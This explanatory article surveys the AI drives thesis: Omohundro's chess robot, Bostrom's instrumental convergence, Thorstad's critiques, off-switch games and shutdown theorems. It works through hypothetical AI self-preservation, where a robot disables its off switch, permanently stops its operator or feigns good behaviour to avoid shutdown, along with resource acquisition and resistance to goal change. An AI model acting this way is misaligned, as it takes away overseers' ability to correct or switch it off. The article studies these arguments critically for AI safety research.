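# The AI drives thesis: self-preservation, resource acquisition and what counts as a maximiser

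## What the AI drives thesis claims

The AI drives thesis is the claim that most sufficiently capable goal-directed systems, whatever their goals, will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources unless something counteracts this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the thesis the form that people still debate. He posted the paper in November 2007, and it appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI (artificial general intelligence) Conference in February 2008. Later writers usually cite it as 2008. His example is a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. If the robot is capable enough and its builders take no special precautions, Omohundro expects it to resist being turned off, break into other computers and copy itself onto them, and take resources without regard for whom it hurts. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript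 of his ten-minute presentation of the paper, he compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro's chess-playing robot is a hypothetical example, and his argument does not depend on chess. He argues that the same pressures act on a system with any goal, whether its builders use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. If he is right, a machine with a harmless goal may still be harmful, and someone who gives a machine an innocent task still has to ask what else it will do to complete it.

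### Goals, utilities and world models

The argument uses a few terms from philosophy and economics. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, companies and some programs. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For someone who saves up for a train ticket to the coast because they love the sea, being by the sea is a final goal and buying the ticket is an instrumental one. If trains became free, the person would stop saving but still want to go to the sea.

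A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. For example, a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella might rate staying dry with empty hands at 10, staying dry with an umbrella at 8, and getting wet at 0. These ratings are a utility function, but they do not alone determine whether to carry the umbrella, because the walker does not know whether it will rain.

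*Expected utility* deals with the uncertainty. For each action, multiply the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose leaving an umbrella at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while carrying it has a utility of 8 in any weather. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent carries it. With a 10% chance of rain, that figure rises to 9, so the agent leaves it at home. A utility function can reward anything, such as winning at chess, making paperclips or being kind to strangers. In *Rational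 agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players, and so gives no weight to the life of the roboticist standing next to the plug.

A *world model* is a system's internal representation of how things are and how its actions would change them. A car's navigation unit has a simple one, since it holds a map of the roads and can work out where a left turn leads. But the map does not include the unit, its battery or the driver who might switch it off, so the unit cannot use it to plan how to keep the battery charged. The chess robot's model must be much wider. It must include the robot, the plug and the roboticist, and the fact that the robot will play no more games if someone pulls the plug.

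### The drives

Omohundro's 2008 paper takes the drives in this order:

- self-improvement, which includes building a model of its own workings so that a change does not go wrong;
- making its goals clear, by writing them down as an explicit utility function;
- rationality, in the economist's sense of choosing roughly as an expected utility maximiser would;
- keeping its utility function safe from modification, and its measurement of utility safe from corruption (a chess robot that scores itself by a counter of games won could simply turn up the counter);
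- self-protection;
- acquiring resources, and using them efficiently.

The resources in question are very basic: space, time, matter and usable energy.

Omohundro's list of drives has changed over the years. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The 2013 version also has four groups, but self-improvement replaces creativity, and Omohundro now treats guarding the utility function as a kind of self-protection. Self-preservation and resource acquisition are on every list, and most of the later dispute is about those two.

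Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". They are defaults, and he thinks designers can override them. He advises building machines with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, much as societies do with dangerous people. A counterexample to the thesis would therefore be a capable machine that let its operators switch it off although nobody had tried to make it do so, rather than one that had been trained to. Testing the thesis also requires identifying the counteracting influence independently of the good behaviour it supposedly produced. Otherwise any machine without the drives could be explained as one in which something had counteracted them, and no observation would count against the thesis.

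### Bostrom's restatement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but dropped the word "drive", which suggests an urge like hunger. He points out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill in a tax return, although most people in modern societies do it because failing to would interfere with much else that they want. Similarly, the agents he has in mind pursue something because they have worked out that it is useful.

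Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. *Instrumental convergence* is the overlap in instrumental goals among agents with different final goals. He claims that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He sorts these things into five categories, which match Omohundro's drives fairly closely.

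| What the agent seeks | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| To stay in operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| To keep its final goals as they are | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| To think and decide better | Self-improvement, rationality | Cognitive enhancement |
| To get more out of what it has | Efficiency | Technological perfection |
| To have more to work with | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |

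Bostrom's restatement changes the claim as well as the vocabulary. Omohundro's paper is about sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", whereas Bostrom writes of "many" agents and of what is "likely". He also argues that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice what would be useful to it. He pairs the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that a mind's intermediate goals are partly predictable even though its final goals may be impossible to guess.

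Bostrom also attaches conditions to each category. Self-preservation matters to an agent whose goal concerns the future, but a program that can copy itself exactly may care little about any particular copy, so long as something with the same goals survives. An agent with reliable advisers has less need to be intelligent itself. An agent may even change its final goals, for instance by making promise-keeping one of them so that others will trust it in a bargain. Gathering resources takes effort, and an agent that lacks efficient technology for it, or has rivals of similar strength, may find that it isn't worth the effort.

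Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent with no rivals would have reason to gather resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals, including some that look modest. If its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, for example, it could make them and then use further resources to check the count again and again. It would continue for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The phrase "instrumental convergence" can therefore refer to either of two claims in Bostrom's paper, a mild one about what tends to be useful or a drastic one about a single unopposed machine.

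### Three claims of different strength

In the middle of Bostrom's formulation stands the word "implying", and it is there that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides it. He separates two claims that Bostrom runs together, and adds one more that arguments about catastrophe need:

- *Goal realization*: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
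- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money shows the difference between goal realization and goal pursuit. It would help Thorstad with many of his goals, as it would help almost anyone, so goal realization is true of money. That does not mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal realization concerns goals taken one at a time, while goal pursuit concerns agents, who have many goals and will not always give up the rest for the sake of one. Predicting what an agent will do about something useful therefore requires knowing what else it values, and how much.

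Goal pursuit still holds for money, within limits. Thorstad, like most people, hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would greatly harm others to get money or influence, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Most people could not get such control, but he adds that most would not want it even if they could. Supporting catastrophic goal pursuit therefore requires evidence of how far agents will go, not just evidence that they will pursue these goals to some extent. Catastrophic goal pursuit usually concerns *power*, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, though each formal model defines it differently.

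The bank robbery example is a weaker objection to the claim about the chess robot than to the generalisation from it. Thorstad has scruples that weigh against the money, but the robot has none, because Omohundro has given it a utility function that contains only chess. The step from usefulness to pursuit is therefore short for the robot, which would rob a bank if doing so raised the expected number of games won, with the risks counted in. The example casts more doubt on whether machines with many goals, or with goals absorbed from people, would behave in the same way. Thorstad also raises, but leaves to others, the question of whether artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising them.

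Some of the quarrel over the thesis may come from people defending one of these claims while their opponents attack another. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the thesis to a piece of advice: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while you are off, you should try to stay on. He is exasperated that very intelligent people dispute this, when his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to his friends. But "should" here means only that staying on is useful for the goal. That is an instance of goal realization, which few critics need to deny. In his 2013 post, he says the robot *will* do these things, which is goal pursuit. The academic literature has the same ambiguity. Thorstad lists several recent papers that define instrumental convergence as usefulness alone and then assume or argue that pursuit follows.

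The AI drives thesis, as worded at the head of this section, is the claim that AI systems pursue certain goals, with a proviso. Proof that avoiding shutdown would be useful to most agents is not enough to establish the thesis. The thesis could also be true even if no machine ever came close to disempowering anyone.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh draw a related distinction in *AI prediction case study 5*, where they examine Omohundro's paper as one of several famous predictions about AI. They separate the weak claim that an AI of some generic design *could* end up with these drives from the strong claim that it very likely *would*. They judge the weak claim nearly certain, but think the strong one rests on extra assumptions that Omohundro does not defend.

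### The objection and three kinds of maximiser

Critics reply that the thesis holds only for a trivial kind of maximiser. They argue that a definition broad enough to cover every system can't be used to predict what a machine will do, while one narrow enough to imply the drives fits only an imagined, single-minded chess player. "Maximiser" is used for three different things, which need separate names before we can judge this objection.

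An *as-if maximiser* is anything whose behaviour can be described as maximising some function. Any behaviour can be described this way. For example, a stone lying in a field maximises the function that equals 1 when it lies still and 0 otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues observe that any sequence of decisions fits some utility function, though that function may have to be very complicated or obscure.

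A *task-bound maximiser* is a program that optimises within a fixed, limited set of states and moves. The standard example is an ordinary chess engine, which compares board positions and can make only legal chess moves. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, argues against Omohundro mainly on the grounds that such a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it.

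A *single-goal planner* is an idealised agent that models the whole world, including itself, and plans without limit to increase one quantity. Omohundro's robot is an example. It plays chess, as the chess engine does, but it can also take actions outside the game, such as hiding the plug so that nobody can switch it off.

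## Omohundro's argument, worked through with a chess robot

Omohundro's robot has the sole goal of winning as many games of chess as possible, and it picks the action with the highest expected number of wins. Omohundro derives all the drives from this rule, so nobody has to program the robot to avoid being switched off or to acquire money.

### From chess to the drives

Self-protection follows most directly, since an unplugged robot wins no games. The robot therefore has a reason to stay plugged in, unless doing so would prevent more wins than it allows. Omohundro argues that if the robot predicts the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The same reasoning applies to accidents and theft. He expects the robot to toughen its body, store its data more than once, defend itself against hackers and keep copies of itself in different places,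 since most damage is local. He thinks it would still protect itself if it had copies, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of theirs.

The argument also applies to much smaller goals than playing thousands of games. In a 2016 Scientific American article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It too has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch anything while it is off.

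Similar reasoning leads the robot to acquire resources. Chess takes computation, and money buys chess books and lessons, so the robot does better with more of both. Getting resources early also helps, because the robot can use them for longer and rivals can't take them first. Most matter and energy are in space, so a robot with a long future has a reason to go there. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro imagines the dismay of someone who set out to build a chess machine and finds that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship".

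To predict that an agent will do something, you need to show that it has no better option, not just that the action beats doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get you there, but so would a $400 one. It is plausible that the chess robot has no better option than to get more resources in some way, because it is hard to think of how it could win the most games without ever getting more of anything. This is much less plausible for a particular method, such as robbing banks, because giving chess lessons may be a better use of the robot's time. Omohundro's argument therefore supports the prediction that the robot will seek money better than it supports any prediction about how.

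Goal preservation depends on which utility function the robot uses to judge a change. Suppose someone offers to alter the robot so that it plays checkers as well. The altered robot might be satisfied with playing both games, but the robot has to decide before the change, when its utility function counts only chess. It refuses because a future with some checkers in it has fewer chess wins. In his conference talk, Omohundro gives the more dramatic example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. If an agent instead judged each future by the goal it would have then, it would have a reason to adopt a goal that was very easy to satisfy.

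Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this step in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that a rational agent has no instrumental need to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Once the robot has given up chess, it is no longer failing to pursue any goal it has, so it never acts irrationally. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality alone forbids any agent to drop a goal. It is weaker against Omohundro's robot, which uses its present utility function to compare whole futures before it acts, because a future in which it drops chess contains fewer wins. A short-sighted machine that compared only the immediate results of its actions would not have this reason to protect its goal.

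The case for efficiency is less contentious. If the robot can find a faster way to search for moves, it only has to find it once to benefit in every later game, so it should look early. It also has to divide its existing resources between tasks. Suppose another gigabyte of memory would bring three extra wins if used for openings but only one if used for endgames. The robot should move memory from endgames to openings until an extra gigabyte would bring the same number of wins in either place. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and also applies it to the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs.

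The same reasoning applies to the robot improving its whole design. A change that makes it a stronger player helps in every future game, but a careless change could damage its goal for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects the robot to study its own workings and write down its goal clearly before it alters anything. He also expects it to become a more consistent utility maximiser as it improves itself, but that claim needs a separate argument.

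He doubts that designers could prevent this by forbidding the robot to change its own code. If they locked the code, or gave the robot a kind of nausea at the thought of editing it, the robot could write a separate program to do the improved thinking. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro adds that it could hire someone else to act for it. These workarounds assume that the robot is clever enough to find them, and that the designers have blocked one route to a goal without changing the goal.

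### When a system would change its own goal

Omohundro allows for exceptions to goal preservation. In the conference talk, Omohundro gives three, all of which arise because a utility function has to be stored somewhere physical:

- The goal may refer to the stored function itself. For example, a system might value the total time for which the function inside it has the value zero. The best way to achieve that is to overwrite the function.
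- The function may take up a lot of storage. A system might then delete the parts that cover situations it never expects to meet, and use the space for something else.
- A change may deter an enemy. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

To illustrate the last of these, suppose a rival is thinking of stealing the chess robot's processors. Taking revenge afterwards would win no games, so a robot that values only wins would not bother, and a rival that knows this can steal safely. But if the robot first rewrites its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge harms the robot itself, and lets the rival inspect the result, the rival may decide against the theft. The robot then keeps its processors and wins more games than it would have with its original goal. This works only if the rival can check that the change is real.

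In his 2013 text, Omohundro adds cases in which a system gives up part of its goal in a bargain. A very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products in exchange for money. A defeated military system might accept a goal that keeps some of what it wanted, rather than be destroyed. A criminal system might agree to value obeying the law if that keeps it out of prison. The chess robot would also bargain under enough pressure. If refusing checkers means certain shutdown and 0 wins, while accepting checkers still lets it win 2,500 games of chess, the robot accepts. It defends its goal only as long as that leads to more wins, so someone who can shut it down has some power to renegotiate the goal.

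A few goals directly oppose the other drives. Omohundro mentions the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible, and the case of a weaker AI that gives way to a stronger one with the same goal.

### Whether to resist the off switch

So far the argument has been that staying on is better than being off, and that more is better than less. Numbers show when the difference is large enough to act on. Suppose the robot scores 1 for each win and expects 5,000 more wins if it stays on. There is a 10% chance that the roboticist will switch it off before it wins any of them. The robot can prevent this for certain, but the effort would mean 100 fewer wins.

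Accept the risk: 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 4,500

Resist: 5,000 − 100 = 4,900

The robot resists shutdown whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the number of wins at stake, is greater than the number of wins it would lose by preventing it. Here the product is 500 and prevention would lose it 100 wins, so the robot resists. If the chance of shutdown were below 2%, the product would be under 100 and the robot would leave the switch alone.

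The next table changes the example in several ways. For the single game, it assumes that the robot has an 80% chance of winning.

| Situation | Accept the risk | Resist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4,500 | 4,900 | Resist |
| The goal is only to win today's game, which ends before anyone uses the switch | 0.8 | 0.8 at most | Accept |
| Disobedience costs 1,000 wins | 4,500 | 3,900 | Accept |
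| Disobedience costs 1,000 wins, and the chance of shutdown is 50% | 2,500 | 3,900 | Resist |
| An equally good robot with the same goal takes over after a shutdown | 5,000 | 4,900 | Accept |

With only today's game to win, the robot has no reason to resist being switched off, because the game will be over before anyone reaches for the switch. Any effort it spent on the switch could only distract it from playing. But even this small goal would give it a reason to resist if the roboticist might pull the plug in the middle of the game. If there were a 10% chance of that, accepting the risk would lower the robot's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.72. If resisting prevented the shutdown but distracted the robot enough to lower its chance by one percentage point, it would still have a 0.79 chance. Russell's coffee robot is in this position, since someone might switch it off on the way to the café.

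A penalty for disobedience also works only within limits. The penalty and the effort of resisting, which is equivalent to 100 wins, add up to a loss of 1,100 wins, so the robot accepts the risk of shutdown only while its expected loss from shutdown is smaller. With 5,000 wins at stake, it accepts up to a 22% chance of shutdown and resists above that. A longer future also makes it more likely to resist. With 50,000 wins ahead of it and a 10% chance of shutdown, the robot can expect 45,000 wins if it accepts and 48,900 if it resists. A designer who picks a fixed penalty therefore has to guess how much the robot will later have to lose.

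The last row illustrates Bostrom's point about copies with numbers. The copy would win as many games as the original was expected to, so the original has no reason to protect itself. If the replacement were better at chess, the robot would choose to be switched off. The robot values its survival only as a means to winning, which Arbital compares to the way a chess program values a pawn. A strong program usually protects its pawns, but it has no rule for doing so and will sacrifice one whenever that makes checkmate more likely.

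The robot may also have better options than the two in the example. Suppose that by being helpful and predictable, it could reduce the chance of shutdown from 10% to 1%, but would give up 5 wins. Its expected total would be 0.99 × 5,000 − 5 = 4,945 wins, more than it would get by disabling the switch. It would then behave well for the same reason that it resisted shutdown before. The roboticist could not tell from this good behaviour whether it would continue once disabling the switch meant giving up fewer wins.

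### What the argument assumes

These variations show that the robot has a reason to resist only under certain conditions:

- It has preferences about outcomes in the world, here the number of games it wins over the years. A program that only rated the possible moves in the position on the board would lose nothing if someone switched it off between games.
- Its goal is open-ended, or at least unfinished at the time when someone might use the switch.
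- Its world model contains the off switch and the effect of pressing it. A robot that didn't know about the switch would expect 5,000 wins from carrying on as usual, and would see no point in spending 100 of them on protection.
- It has actions that can reach the switch, either directly or through other people and machines. Without them, 4,500 is the best the robot can do, however well it understands the danger.
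- Its utility function has no opposing term that outweighs the wins it would save.

Omohundro's robot meets all of these conditions because he describes it that way, while a task-bound chess engine lacks at least the model and the actions. Many possible machines fall between the two, meeting some conditions but not others, so asking whether a machine "has a goal" isn't enough.

The world-model condition may not always hold, because a system might learn to seek computing power by trial and error. Arbital says that a system will normally see computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more computing power. But a system without that understanding might still succeed more often after its programmers give it more computing power, and training may then reinforce whatever it did to get the extra power.

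The opposing term is the condition designers can most easily aim at, and Omohundro recommends that they do. In *The Future of Computing*, an article he wrote as president of the company Self-Aware Systems, he suggests that early systems should place a high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances and a low value on resources outside a fixed pool. They should also need human approval to modify themselves. He compares these limits to scaffolding around an unfinished stone building. The limited systems would help people design and test freer ones. He accepts that the limits would make the early systems less powerful.

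He also shows how such a term can fail. Suppose the chess robot has learned to rob people at cash machines for money. If its designers make it averse to being within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people eleven feet away. If they make it averse to taking things by force, it can hire someone else to do it. Each patch forbids one method but leaves the robot's reason for stealing in place. He therefore wants robots to care from the start about the people they affect, since a finished robot would resist having that concern added later.

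A term that rewards shutdown can also be too strong. If the chess robot received the equivalent of 6,000 wins for shutting down on request, it would do better to provoke the request than to play its 5,000 winning games. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. He proves in one of them that an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and that an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

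The theorem generalises the chess robot's arithmetic, and its conclusion can be avoided in a similar way. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that one of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result. A robot that loses 1,000 wins' worth of utility by disobeying doesn't meet this condition. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to interfering with the button. Thorstad thinks this reply assumes too much, because an agent would need special training about buttons only if it was otherwise willing to ignore what people had asked of it.

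Thorstad also applies his point about agents with many goals to shutdown. If a robot's goals include the roboticist's safety and doing what its owners ask, as well as winning at chess, staying on may help it win without serving its goals as a whole.

Another solution is to stop the robot from comparing long futures with short ones. The chess robot ranks both by number of wins, so it prefers a long life with 5,000 wins to a shorter one with none. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal to build agents with no preference between futures of different lengths. Thorstad reports an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The agents learned to choose roughly at random between shorter and longer games, while collecting nearly as many coins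 as possible in each. Thorstad objects that such agents can give up a great deal. If the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins, an agent of this kind would still choose the shorter one about half the time.

### A robot unsure of its goal

In all these examples, the robot has no uncertainty about its objective, so the roboticist's decision to press the switch gives it no new information about the value of winning at chess. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that tries to maximise what is good for a human but is uncertain what that is.

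The robot moves first and has three options. It can carry out some action at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and chooses accordingly, the options compare like this:

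Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the robot waits and leaves the switch working. The human will stop it exactly when going ahead would do harm, which saves an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in their game, if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps the robot in the same way that seeing a test result helps a patient decide on an operation, because the information may change the decision and can't make it worse.

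The robot in this game is still an expected utility maximiser, but it differs from the chess robot in what it maximises and how it interprets the switch. The chess robot treats a 10% chance of shutdown as a random hazard, like lightning. If shutdown were random in the off-switch game too, the robot would have no reason to wait. If the switch fired half the time regardless of the action's value, for example, the expected value of waiting would be only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Thorstad uses the same idea against the claim that powerful agents would be hard to stop. An agent that cares about people should take an urgent request to shut down seriously, because it is evidence that something has gone badly wrong. That evidence would not matter to a robot that cares only about chess.

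A human who makes mistakes is less useful to the robot. Suppose the human is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the action is good or bad. If the error rate is 10%, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−10) = 5, which is still better than the 2 the robot expects from acting immediately. At 40%, waiting is also worth 2, so it has no advantage. Above 40%, the robot acts without waiting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

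The robot's confidence has a similar effect. Suppose it becomes 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is now worth 9, and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.5, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, acting at once and waiting for a perfect human are both worth 10, and any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. A robot that keeps learning about what people want may therefore have less and less reason to let them decide. That is fine if it has learned correctly, but a robot that is certain and mistaken will bypass its human just as readily.

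Sometimes we would want a machine to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, since the car can work out what it should do and the toddler can't judge. They also study a human who errs more often when less is at stake, and find the same tension between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem differently and again finds that, when the human is fallible, the robot defers only if it is uncertain.

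A robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything worth proposing to them, so designers shouldn't make robots as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers expect oversight to become harder to maintain as AI systems make more complex decisions.

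The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that did might not be certain to learn what people really prefer.

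*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even when a human is perfectly rational, a robot trying to help her will sometimes avoid being switched off if it knows things she doesn't. Suppose the robot wants to install a program that looks dangerous to its owner. The robot has seen a test showing that the program is safe, but it can't share the result. Given what she knows, the owner would be right to press the switch, but the robot has good reason to expect that this would leave her worse off.

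## Do capable agents have to become utility maximisers?

Omohundro describes his chess robot as an expected utility maximiser, but he applies his conclusions even to systems whose builders never gave them a utility function. He argues that a system that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser will have weaknesses that waste its resources, and that a system that can rewrite itself will look for these weaknesses and remove them. In his 2008 conference talk, he therefore predicts that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on one architecture.

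If that step fails, the drives may still appear in machines that happen to be maximisers, but someone would have to show which machines those are.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The step relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

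- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when that chance is low enough.
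- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function over the possible outcomes. If its preferences violate any axiom, no utility function over those outcomes describes its choices in this way.

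The axioms also provide a way to find the utilities. Suppose a robot prefers chess to checkers and checkers to standing idle. We give chess a utility of 1 and idleness a utility of 0. We then offer the robot a choice between checkers for certain and a gamble between chess and idleness, and change the odds until it is indifferent. If that happens at a 60% chance of chess, checkers has a utility of 0.6. We can then predict choices that we haven't tested. A coin flip between chess and checkers has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the robot will prefer it to a 70% chance of chess and a 30% chance of idleness, which has an expected utility of 0.7.

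The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms. It doesn't cover losses, rivals or self-improvement, and it gives no reason why an agent that breaks the axioms should come to satisfy them, so Omohundro needs a separate argument for that.

### Money pumps

The usual argument that capable agents must become utility maximisers relies on the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers a clock to a book, a chessboard to a clock, and a book to a chessboard. It will pay one coin to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with the book and 30 coins, and meets a trader who has the clock and the chessboard.

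| Trade | The agent now has | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Book | 30 |
| Book and one coin for the clock | Clock | 29 |
| Clock and one coin for the chessboard | Chessboard | 28 |
| Chessboard and one coin for the book | Book | 27 |

Each round costs the agent three coins and leaves it with what it had at the start. After ten rounds it still has its book but no money. In Omohundro's example, which involves no trader, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better.

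Omohundro adds a reason to expect an AI to come closer to maximising utility than a person or an animal does. Market competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, but a self-improving machine could look for weaknesses in itself that nobody has exploited yet. He thinks it would have an incentive to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

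This is a good argument against circular preferences, but the theorem has other requirements. One is continuity, and nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate it, as the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) explains in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* Suppose an agent won't accept any risk, however small, of a particular disaster. It will pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. Some designers may even prefer machines like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities that make some things infinitely more important than others, which violates continuity.

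Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents must satisfy the other axioms. Thorstad cites Lara Buchak's challenge to independence and Larry Temkin's to transitivity. These disputes don't settle what machines will do, since a machine could satisfy an axiom that rationality doesn't require or violate one that it does require.

### Whether removing every weakness is worth the cost

Omohundro's proviso about expense matters more than he suggests. Suppose the agent with the book meets a dishonest trader once a year and loses three coins each time, or 150 coins over 50 years. If finding and repairing every inconsistency in its preferences would cost 500 coins' worth of computing, the agent should accept the loss. If a trader could run the pump a thousand times a day, the losses would exceed the cost of repair, but the agent could then stop dealing with that trader.

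Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that the theorem doesn't imply that anything will drive an AI to become an expected utility maximiser. Working out the expected utility of every possible action takes too much computing for any real machine, as Omohundro accepts, so a machine can get only part of the benefit of maximising. People aren't expected utility maximisers either. They fall for extended warranties and marketing tricks, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same obvious trick. An AI that was equally good at avoiding repeated losses would have little reason to rebuild itself as a maximiser. A group of agents might even agree to stay somewhat irrational to get on with one another.

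Becoming a maximiser is also risky, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent with many vague values might forget one when writing its utility function and lose what it valued for good. Armstrong and colleagues think an agent with a limited understanding of itself could reasonably decide that this is too dangerous. If systems will guard their goals, as Omohundro argues, then some have a reason not to become maximisers.

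Some of their evidence from human behaviour is less convincing. They point out that people turn down high-powered careers and give up some of their mental ability for other pleasures. But a perfect expected utility maximiser that valued leisure or pleasure might do the same. These examples are evidence that not everyone seeks power and intelligence above all else, but not that anyone's preferences break the axioms.

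Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's paper works much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also think it could serve as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves that economists use for human buyers and sellers. A designer could explain how a particular machine differs from the model, and then ask whether the difference makes it safer.

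Bales examines the argument in more detail. He agrees that developers will put a lot of work into making AI systems competent, and that this will probably make them harder to exploit. But he doubts that it will remove every weakness. Company boards operate under strong commercial pressure, and many of them still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

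- Alice: X, Y, Z
- Bob: Y, Z, X
- Carol: Z, X, Y

On a board of three directors, Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose X over Y, Alice and Bob choose Y over Z, and Bob and Carol choose Z over X. Each director is consistent, but the board could keep switching from X to Z to Y and back to X. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because rivals rarely manage to exploit it or because it has other advantages.

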